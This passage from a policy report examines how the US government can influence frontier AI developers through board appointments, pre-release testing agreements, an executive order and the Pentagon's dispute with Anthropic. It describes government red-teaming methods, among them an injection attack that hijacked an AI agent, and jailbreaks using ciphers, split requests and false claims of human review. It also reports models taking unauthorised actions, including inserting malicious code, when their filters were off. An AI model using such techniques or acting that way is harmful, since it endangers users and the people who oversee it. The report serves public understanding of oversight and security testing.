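Retired officers of the regular forces who draw retirement pay are still subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, and the services can recall them to active duty. The services seldom prosecute or recall them, but the present administration has threatened to. In November 2025 the Pentagon said it might recall Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, for a court-martial after he and other Democrats told troops in a video that they could refuse illegal orders. Hegseth later censured Kelly and tried to reduce his retired rank, but a federal judge blocked him in February 2026.

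The Kelly case shows how an administration could put pressure on a retired officer who displeased it, even a sitting senator, but it is not evidence that retired officers take orders in their civilian jobs. Nakasone has no commander to tell him how to vote on OpenAI's board. If the Army recalled him, people would notice, and he would probably have to give up his board seat.

As a director, he has a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission, which is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The California agreement states that the nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to this mission, and those who also sit on the business's board must take annual training on this. A director who voted for something because the NSA wanted it would be breaking that duty, but nobody could enforce it without finding out why he had voted that way.

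### Executives in the reserves

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI.

Sampson (2026), in *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*, reported that three more joined a year later. They came from the internet company Cloudflare, the investment firm Sutter Hill and Reddit's management, according to Stan (2026), in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow*, so none came from a leading model developer. The Navy now has a similar plan to bring technology experts into its Reserve by commissioning them directly as officers, according to Harper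 (2026), in *Navy’s new innovation unit seen as key pipeline*.

These executives caused less alarm than Nakasone, but Weil and Bosworth had much more control over products than he did. A chief product officer can change what goes into a chatbot without asking the board, and can instruct the people who build it.

Their duty to the state is also more immediate. Reserve officers swear an oath, must obey orders while on duty, and can be called up. For most of the year, though, they are civilians, and military law applies to part-time reservists only when they are training or on active service. Even then, under the military's manual for courts-martial, an order must relate to military duty. A general who ordered a reservist to alter his employer's chatbot would have a weak legal basis, and the reservist could refuse.

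A reserve commission may affect an executive in less formal ways. Someone who spends part of the year solving the Army's problems, among officers he respects, may come to share their view of what a model should do. He might loosen a model's refusal that frustrates soldiers, without being asked. The watchdogs Stan mentions worried about conflicts of interest. The usual fear with such arrangements is that an executive will steer the Army's money towards his employer. That would be corrupt, but it would give the company influence over the state and not the reverse.

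### Advisers, trustees and a serving official

Anthropic announced an advisory council on national security in August 2025. Its members included Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary, David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who had succeeded Joyce at the NSA. Such a council can advise Anthropic on what to build or avoid, but it has no vote on releases and no authority over engineers.

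Anthropic's trustees have more power than council members. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in it, elects some of its directors. In June 2025 the trust added Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. Trustees help choose the directors who oversee Anthropic's management, so Fontaine is even further removed from control of the model weights than Nakasone is. Neither role obliges its holder to obey the government.

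Having former officials as advisers did not make Anthropic comply with the Pentagon. Six months after it announced the council, the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms, whatever its advisers recommended in private. Their presence also did not protect it from being designated a supply chain risk.

OpenAI made its newest appointment of this kind on 2 November 2026, when it named Dan Driscoll, formerly the civilian head of the Army, as a senior counsellor on national security. He will deal with allied governments and help the company's own teams understand the "operational needs" of national security institutions. His role gives the military an open way to tell the people who build models what it wants. OpenAI can decline to do what the military wants, and Driscoll has no continuing duty to obey orders because of his old job.

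Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, reports that Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, saw a possible conflict of interest. Federal law temporarily restricts how former senior officials may lobby their old departments. Those rules protect the government from companies, but they still allow a former official to tell a company what the government would like, as long as he reveals no secrets.

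Paul Christiano was a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the government's model-testing unit, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, and he still works for the government. In his government job, he will stay out of all model evaluations and everything that concerns OpenAI. The Foundation announced no matching restriction on his committee work. On paper this is a closer tie than Nakasone's, because a serving federal employee now has a say in whether a public model is safe to release.

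Christiano has attracted less suspicion, with some reason. He has spent most of his career on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and he led OpenAI's research on it from 2017 to 2021. CAISI is also not an intelligence agency. Because he is recused, his superiors in government have no proper reason to discuss OpenAI with him. But the recusal depends on him and his superiors to observe it, and outsiders cannot check whether they do.

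### What a security clearance adds

Many people in these roles have held security clearances, as have the engineers OpenAI sends to the military under its contract. Anyone given access to classified information signs a nondisclosure agreement that normally binds them for life, and they can be prosecuted for breaking it. The agreement does not oblige them to do what an agency asks or give any official the right to demand a change to a product.

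Secrecy can still help conceal a change that somebody has agreed to make. An engineer who learned that a public model had been altered under a classified programme could not lawfully tell users or journalists, but could go to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress. The executive order on classification also forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law. These protections matter most for plainly illegal changes and help less where the government's lawyers have written an opinion that the change is lawful. An engineer may also doubt that any official channel will be sympathetic in such a case.

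The government can also take clearances away, and courts rarely overrule it. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, the former cybersecurity official who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. He also suspended clearances held by others at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, and Krebs resigned within days. The government could do the same to an AI developer with cleared staff. Unlike a threat to cancel a contract, this would also affect individual employees, some of whom could be unable to do their jobs.

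### Espionage, sales or control?

Foreign governments have strong reasons to spy on these companies, because anyone who steals the single file containing a model's weights gets most of the value of an expensive training run. Insiders are also a threat. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Few people know more about this kind of theft than former leaders of the NSA, which carries it out and defends against it. Refusing to hire any of them would make a developer more vulnerable to Chinese theft and probably wouldn't make it harder for the US government to influence.

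OpenAI wanted Nakasone's help because of his security expertise, but that does not quite explain why it gave him a vote on releases, since Joyce could advise the company without one. The usual explanation is that a board needs someone who can tell when managers' assurances about security are wrong. A company may also hire former officials to help it sell to their old departments. Driscoll's job fits this commercial explanation best, and winning sales is a more ordinary motive than protecting the weights or serving the NSA.

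The appointments don't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI might have made the same ones for any of these reasons. The committee's records would be more informative. If each of the two delays followed a test result that outside experts could reproduce, the committee was probably doing its stated job. If the committee required a refusal on a subject that mattered to the NSA and had no test result to support it, that would look much worse. It would also help to know whether Nakasone leaves the room when directors discuss his former agencies. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon contract.

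OpenAI's February agreement with the Pentagon excluded the NSA by default. This is slight evidence against the idea that OpenAI appointed Nakasone to give his old agency access, but a secret arrangement would not appear in a published agreement.

Stronger evidence would have to come from the development of the models themselves. A log of every change to the weights would show whether anyone had bypassed the normal reviews, provided the engineers making the changes could not edit it. Testimony from an engineer who had received an unexplained request might also show this. Several people have left OpenAI and criticised it in public since Nakasone joined, and none is known to have described such a request. That is some evidence that no such requests were made, but an engineer who received one under a classified programme would be the least free to mention it.

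## What do government testers get before a model is released?

The US government signed its first agreements to test unreleased models in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025, would receive major new models from both companies before and after release. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department with no police or intelligence powers. NIST announced that the institute would also work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The government therefore openly intended, from the beginning, for its tests to affect the models the public uses.

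Before the end of 2024, the two institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, though they were not required to. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

### The agreements with CAISI

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to suit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI strategy. Those agreements were with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to heise online's *US agency to review AI models before release*. CAISI reported in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

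Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, while the public product keeps its refusals and filters. These versions let testers learn what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. If the ordinary Claude declines to explain how to break into a power station's controls, a tester can't tell from the refusal whether it could.

Staff from other agencies may take part in the testing, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which included the NSA when the government set it up in November 2024. The agreements also support testing on classified systems. An intelligence agency could therefore have worked through CAISI to examine a model that rarely refuses requests before the agency had any formal testing role of its own, although CAISI has not named the agencies whose staff took part.

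CAISI lists "voluntary product improvements" among the things the agreements support. On a plain reading, testers may suggest changes and companies may refuse them. CAISI gave no examples and did not explain what happens when a company refuses. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation* describes the work as testing the company's models and assessing their safeguards. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute at the same time.

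Meta was missing from the list. It had no agreement on 24 June 2026 but hoped to sign one soon, according to *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026). *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) reported the same day that the government was urging the company to share its models for review. Neither Meta nor the Commerce Department appears to have announced a signature since. Meta accepted a separate White House arrangement in August, so it has probably agreed to some form of testing, but it is uncertain whether it has an agreement with CAISI.

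### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, about a month after the new CAISI agreements. Hours before a planned signing ceremony, he had rejected an earlier draft that would have given the government 90 days with each model. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes his adviser David Sacks, who called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases.

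Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. They also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA then decides whether a model has reached that score, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and others.

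The developer may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and use. It may also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, who will receive the model early. The 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer opened a model to the agencies on 1 April, gave it to a group of banks and power companies on 1 May and launched it on 1 June, the government would have had access two months before ordinary users.

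Another clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government gets no veto over a launch and that developers keep control of its timing. That is a fair reading of the order, but the clause limits only the powers that this part creates. The government keeps its other powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, against Anthropic.

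Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that a developer can decline the program but not the label, which the NSA applies through a classified test that outsiders cannot see or contest. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but a bank might hesitate to buy a model that the NSA considers dangerous and has not been allowed to examine.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently. These centres already hold clearances and take no money from the developers. Independent assessors would mainly guard against errors in the label. They would help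 less against a secret request to a company, because the official making it would be unlikely to tell them.

The order covers access to models and who receives a model first. It does not authorize anyone to alter a model or to require a developer to alter one.

### The framework that nobody published

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary arrangement with developers. On 3 August a White House official announced that the tests were ready. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official gave no details of what the government would measure or how it would report the results. The next day the White House presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the companies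 agreed to it and that the administration decided not to publish it.

Most public knowledge of the document comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the day of the meeting, reported that a covered model must be closed, state of the art and a risk to national security, but that the framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of its use. Nolan took this to mean that the developer's own staff would be limited in using their model while the government examined it.

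She also reported that companies were told to submit models as close to launch as possible, whereas earlier plans had involved unfinished versions. That timing would limit a tester's ability to tamper with a model, because pre-training and most post-training are finished by then. A tester could still ask for another filter, a little more training or a delay, but it would be too late to influence the data from which the model learned most of what it knows.

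The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unreleased on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose early access, and with it the ability to notice something that American testers had missed or kept quiet about.

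Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, found that companies were confused too, and still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or what was covered. A programme this unsettled would be poorly suited to steering models in secret. But because the text is private, outsiders cannot check whether it asks developers to act on testers' findings or to keep them to themselves.

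The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is the most pessimistic. The think tank, which usually sides with Democrats, argues that a company that watched the government block Anthropic's models cannot treat an invitation as voluntary, and it cites OpenAI's agreement to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It adds that it is "easy to imagine" officials secretly demanding changes to a model's answers before allowing its release. It gives no example of such a demand, but its evidence is strong on when models are released and who may use them. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A company in that position might well accept a change that an official only suggested.

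### Why open-weight models are outside it

Nextgov noted that the White House told developers about the exclusion of open-weight models on 4 August, the same day the National Cyber Director called for worldwide adoption of American ones. According to Axios, the framework also states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

Excluding open-weight models is odd on safety grounds, since a developer cannot recall one that turns out to be dangerous. Nolan observed that the exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American programme could hardly have reached those anyway. Some American makers of open models feared that customers would prefer closed models that the government appeared to have approved.

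Excluding open-weight models from the White House programme slightly reduces the risk of state influence, because the programme would have brought officials and developers together in the weeks before release, the last chance to alter every copy. A company such as Meta has no reason under the framework to show an open-weight model to the NSA before release. It can still do so privately, and CAISI's agreements may cover open models.

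### The NSA moves in and CAISI publishes less

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at a conference on 27 August 2026, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running it inside a government system, or testing it for security. Kosiba did not name any companies or say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model, and his comments did not establish that the new programme was working yet.

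The NSA wants these models partly to use them. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that NSA staff were testing Anthropic's Mythos on the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A related presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The NSA is thus a customer for models that can hack, while its director decides which models are dangerously good at it. The agency has some reason to want the most capable models early, but less obvious reason to want them weakened for everyone else.

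Meanwhile, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the White House was curbing CAISI. In a letter to two senior White House officials later that month, Senator Ted Budd (2026) referred to reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings from tests of advanced models. Budd, a Republican who supports the NSA's involvement, asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing its research where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and the AI companies.

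If there was such an order, CAISI still published some assessments afterwards. It posted one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The next month, it and UK AISI published a joint study of another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and NIST was still inviting comments on its draft guidance for evaluators late in the year. But both assessments concern Chinese models and don't show what the government had found in the latest Claude or ChatGPT.

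The renamed centre's description of its job has a similar gap. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous abilities in general, but it looks for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in the systems of adversaries. The description doesn't give it the task of looking for backdoors in American models, though its staff might report one if they came across it. A foreign government that hopes American testing will certify American models as free of hidden behaviour therefore has no promise that the centre will test for it.

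Representative Lori Trahan is sponsoring a bill to put oversight in a civilian agency. She told readers of Nolan's newsletter that this work belongs where people can see and question it, not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Moving it to a civilian agency would make secret requests harder to hide from Congress but would not end them, since CAISI is already civilian and shares its testing with other agencies.

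### Reading a model and writing to it

A tester who sends questions to a company's server can read the model's answers but cannot change the model. Some testers have more control. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI internet access and turned off their main filters against hacking. The models then took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. Turning off the filters for the institute's runs did not affect the filters on anyone else's account.

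Weights would give testers much more to study. Testing in a classified environment usually requires a copy of the model to run on classified machines, but the "high-security environments" in the August framework could belong to the government, the developer or a cloud company. WilmerHale advises its clients that the handling of weights will need "careful negotiation", so the order leaves this open. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute over export controls. An agency with its own unrestricted copy should have been able to keep using the model, so the NSA was probably relying on a service or a licence that Anthropic could cut off.

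Even with a complete copy of the model, the NSA could not change the public version, just as Los Alamos cannot change ChatGPT through the copy it holds. To alter the weights on the developer's servers, a tester would need an account with permission to replace files there, or help from an employee who had one. Neither CAISI's announcement nor the executive order gives testers this permission, and no report of the framework mentions it.

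Government help with security comes closer to giving the state write access to a model than testing does. The Congressional Research Service says the 5 June memorandum directs the NSA and other agencies to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI. This could include joint research and technical support. Like the mock attacks that Banerjee and Aarne propose, such work could teach an agency how to get into the systems that hold the weights. Advisers don't need passwords, but a company that gave them administrator accounts to make the work easier would be giving the state more access than any test of the model does.

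Government testing could unintentionally weaken the security of the models it examines. Reviewers may ask about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of the company's own attempts to break it. If agencies store those answers in one place, a foreign intelligence service that broke in would learn how to attack several American models at once.

### What companies changed after government testing

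OpenAI and Anthropic both described such changes on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's clearest example involved ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software for its user. CAISI received early access and found two new security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought existing protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI's staff then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which the agent reads text containing hostile instructions while it works.

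The combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. A government agency had thus prompted a change to a public product, and the change also benefited every foreign user of the agent.

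Britain's institute focused on biological weapons. From May 2025 it tested the safeguards OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It had access to unpublished details of the safeguards and to versions of the models without their usual refusals. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by retraining its filters.

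Anthropic says the American and British teams attacked several prototypes of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which check for attempts to get help with especially dangerous weapons. The teams could see the scores that the filters assigned. In one attack they told the system, falsely, that a human had already reviewed the conversation. In others they disguised harmful requests with ciphers or broke them into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak, a method that worked on many different requests, led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than fix only that flaw.

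For each of these changes, a tester wrote up a flaw, and the company's engineers reproduced it and decided what to alter. The companies chose which cases to publish, so those cases are bound to be flattering. But they do show that a government tester's report can lead to changes in a public model, sometimes very quickly.

Anthropic's work on nuclear risks gave the government a larger role in deciding what a public product would block. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American warheads, began testing Claude for nuclear risks in 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had developed a classifier, a separate model that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. The classifier should let through a student's question about how a reactor works, but not a question about how to shape the explosive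 lenses of a bomb.

Because the NNSA could not share weapons secrets and Anthropic did not want to share users' conversations, the NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to generate test conversations. On more than 300 of these, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%.

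Anthropic then ran the classifier on some of its real traffic, where it did raise false alarms. People were asking Claude about nuclear weapons because of news about the Middle East, and Anthropic needed a second check, which looked at groups of conversations together, to identify these conversations as harmless.

Here a security agency's private knowledge determines part of what a public chatbot will flag, and users cannot read the list. If the NNSA had added a topic because it was embarrassing, such as accidents at its own plants, a user would have struggled to tell. But Anthropic's staff could read the list, and items about such accidents would have looked out of place in a filter for bomb designs. Anthropic also announced the project and offered the method to other developers. The filter is the best-documented example so far of a requested change that relies on secret information.

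Testers can also influence models by publishing benchmarks. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions and the first product of its partnership with CAISI. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 advanced models, which answered about half of the questions correctly on average. The best scored roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

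A developer embarrassed by that result might train its next model to refuse more chemistry questions. A pharmacist in Brazil would then get fewer answers because of a choice made in Washington. This is a mild form of state influence over a public model, and it is easy to trace because anyone can read about the test and see what behavior it encourages.

### Would a tester ask for a flaw to stay open?

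The flaws in ChatGPT Agent show why people worry that government testers might keep what they find to themselves. CAISI reported a method that takes over a user's browsing session half the time, which would be very useful to a spy whose target let the agent handle his email. An NSA tester who found something similar in a classified evaluation might prefer not to report it.

Government testers who find a way to fool a model could keep it secret without the company's help. The order tells agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials may decide to withhold a particular result. The NSA has done this with ordinary software. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and told the company only in 2017, after someone had stolen the tool that used it. Under a policy the White House published later that year, agencies must weigh whether to tell the manufacturer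 about a new flaw or keep it for intelligence work. It is unclear whether the policy applies to ways of fooling a language model.

Asking a developer to leave a known flaw unfixed would be a bigger step. Engineers who had seen the report would wonder why nobody was fixing it, and the company would knowingly expose its customers. This would amount to a covert change even if nobody altered any code, because the company would be withholding a repair for the state's benefit and hiding that from users.

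One provision of the order could make such requests more likely, though for other companies' software. It creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury and set up in consultation with the NSA, to coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to fix first. If a model found a flaw in a foreign-made router that the NSA was already exploiting, the agency would have an interest in giving that repair a low priority. But the clearinghouse's purpose is to get flaws fixed, and several agencies with no interest in spying have a say in it.

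A hidden weakness in a model would also be unreliable over the long term. Independent researchers attack the same public models every day and may find it, and the developer may remove it by accident when it trains a replacement a few months later. Most jailbreaks would be of little use to an agency that can get versions with reduced safeguards anyway. The exceptions are flaws that make an AI agent act against its own user, since a government version would not provide those.

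There is no public evidence that the government has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta to leave a flaw unfixed. In every documented case, testers reported flaws and the companies fixed them. This is reasonable evidence that CAISI, a civilian body whose work a British partner checks, has not made such a request. It is weaker evidence about the NSA, whose testing is newer and classified. Developers could make future suspicions easier to settle by publishing when they learned of each flaw a government tester reported and when they fixed it. This would reveal suspiciously slow repairs, but not flaws that testers never reported.

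## Can the government force a developer to change a model?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude, and the government punished it. The dispute is the fullest test so far of what the government can do to a developer that refuses its demands. Three other cases involved different kinds of pressure: an export order that took two models offline, a launch that OpenAI limited on request, and rules about the political slant of models that agencies buy.

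### What Anthropic refused

The best account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction on use. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks a target without a person deciding to fire. Its military terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection.

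Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons. He also thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can buy location records for millions of people, but until recently it lacked the staff to study them all. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

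Both limits existed only in the contract, so deleting the two clauses would not have changed the weights of any model, including the one the public uses. Anthropic could not enforce the limits technically, and it could not see how the military used its models. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The Pentagon could therefore have broken either limit without Anthropic knowing, unless the model refused.

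### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

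The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is punishable by up to a year in prison. The Pentagon routinely uses the act to get parts for weapons. In 2023 President Biden used its information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, but he did not require them to change their models.

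Hegseth could have used the act to demand either the existing Claude Gov, with the same weights but on terms that left out the two clauses, or a retrained model that would do things Claude declines to do. Anthropic's head of policy described his threat in evidence the government did not dispute, and that description fits the first demand better.

Lawyers disagree even about that one. Those who favor the government's position argue that the act covers services as well as goods, and that it would be nearly useless in an emergency if suppliers could attach any conditions they liked. Those opposed argue that the act determines whose order comes first but doesn't change the terms of sale. The Commerce Department's regulations generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic's two limits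 had been in its military terms from the beginning, so it could have called them regular. The government could have replied that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery. The regulations also allow the department to override such a rejection.

A demand for retraining would have been harder to defend. Anthropic could have argued that a Claude with different values was a product it had never sold, and that the First Amendment bars the government from making a company train a model to express views the company rejects. The government would probably have answered that a tool for choosing targets is equipment, and that nobody takes its output for the manufacturer's opinion. Courts have not settled how far training a model counts as speech, and no judge had to decide in this case because Hegseth never invoked the act.

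Forced retraining would also have been difficult in practice, because it takes skilled people who want it to work, and the Pentagon would have struggled to tell whether a failure was honest or the result of reluctant work. Even a successful order would have produced only a separate version for the government. To change the Claude that the public uses, the government would have had to argue that national defence required a change in what ordinary customers receive, which goes far beyond asking for priority on an order of missile parts.

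### The punishment

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

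Read literally, Hegseth's announcement was much more dangerous to Anthropic than losing a contract. Amazon and Google both sell services to the military and rent Anthropic the computers that run Claude. If they had obeyed, Anthropic might have been unable to serve the public. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this ban and did not defend it in court.

The formal designations followed in early March under two laws. Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so that it fails or does something unwanted. Both laws allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from certain work, including work as a subcontractor, but not to order the supplier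 to change its product.

Civilian agencies complied with the president's order at once. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, "per POTUS". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its filter for questions about nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That was far more than its Pentagon contract was worth, so the government had much more leverage over the company than its own spending gave it.

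The Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon is very unlikely to have been finishing a contract with a company it really expected to commit sabotage. The email makes more sense if the designation was partly meant to punish Anthropic or to get better terms from it.

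### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". His main evidence of bad intent was Anthropic's public conduct, as he accused the company of using the negotiations for publicity and of behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation, from press reports in the court record, as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

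At a hearing in March, a government lawyer warned that Anthropic might go beyond complaining and "manipulate the software" so that it no longer did what the military expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

Anthropic answered that it had no way to do this on the Pentagon's systems. After it gives a finished model to the department or a contractor, it cannot view the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. An upgrade requires training a new model to replace the old one. Before the switch, cloud companies and the Pentagon test the new model on realistic tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people.

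The government offered no evidence against this account. By August it had stopped relying on the idea of a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It was also auditing its existing Anthropic software for tampering and did not claim to have found any.

Anthropic's answer holds for a closed network, where the customer keeps a fixed copy of the model, but not for the hosted models that the public uses. A hospital in Manila that uses Claude over the internet keeps no copy and may get little notice of a change to Claude's safeguards. In one filing, the Pentagon said it worried that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". The hospital has more reason to worry about that than the Pentagon does. A developer that could secretly alter a model for its own moral reasons could also do so at the Pentagon's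 request.

This shows only that a developer has the opportunity to do harm. As Lin noted, many suppliers of military software could put something harmful into an update, and the government never explained why its own tests would miss it.

The judges on the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, were more interested in future models. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, Judge Gregory Katsas said in May that the concern about a real-time kill switch could be set aside. The Pentagon would need a newer model within months, and Anthropic would decide how to train it. This argument was stronger than Michael's because a developer has much more control over a model during training than after delivery, and a test before installation can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions.

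### What the courts decided

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review actions under the 2018 law. On 26 March Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation, but she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

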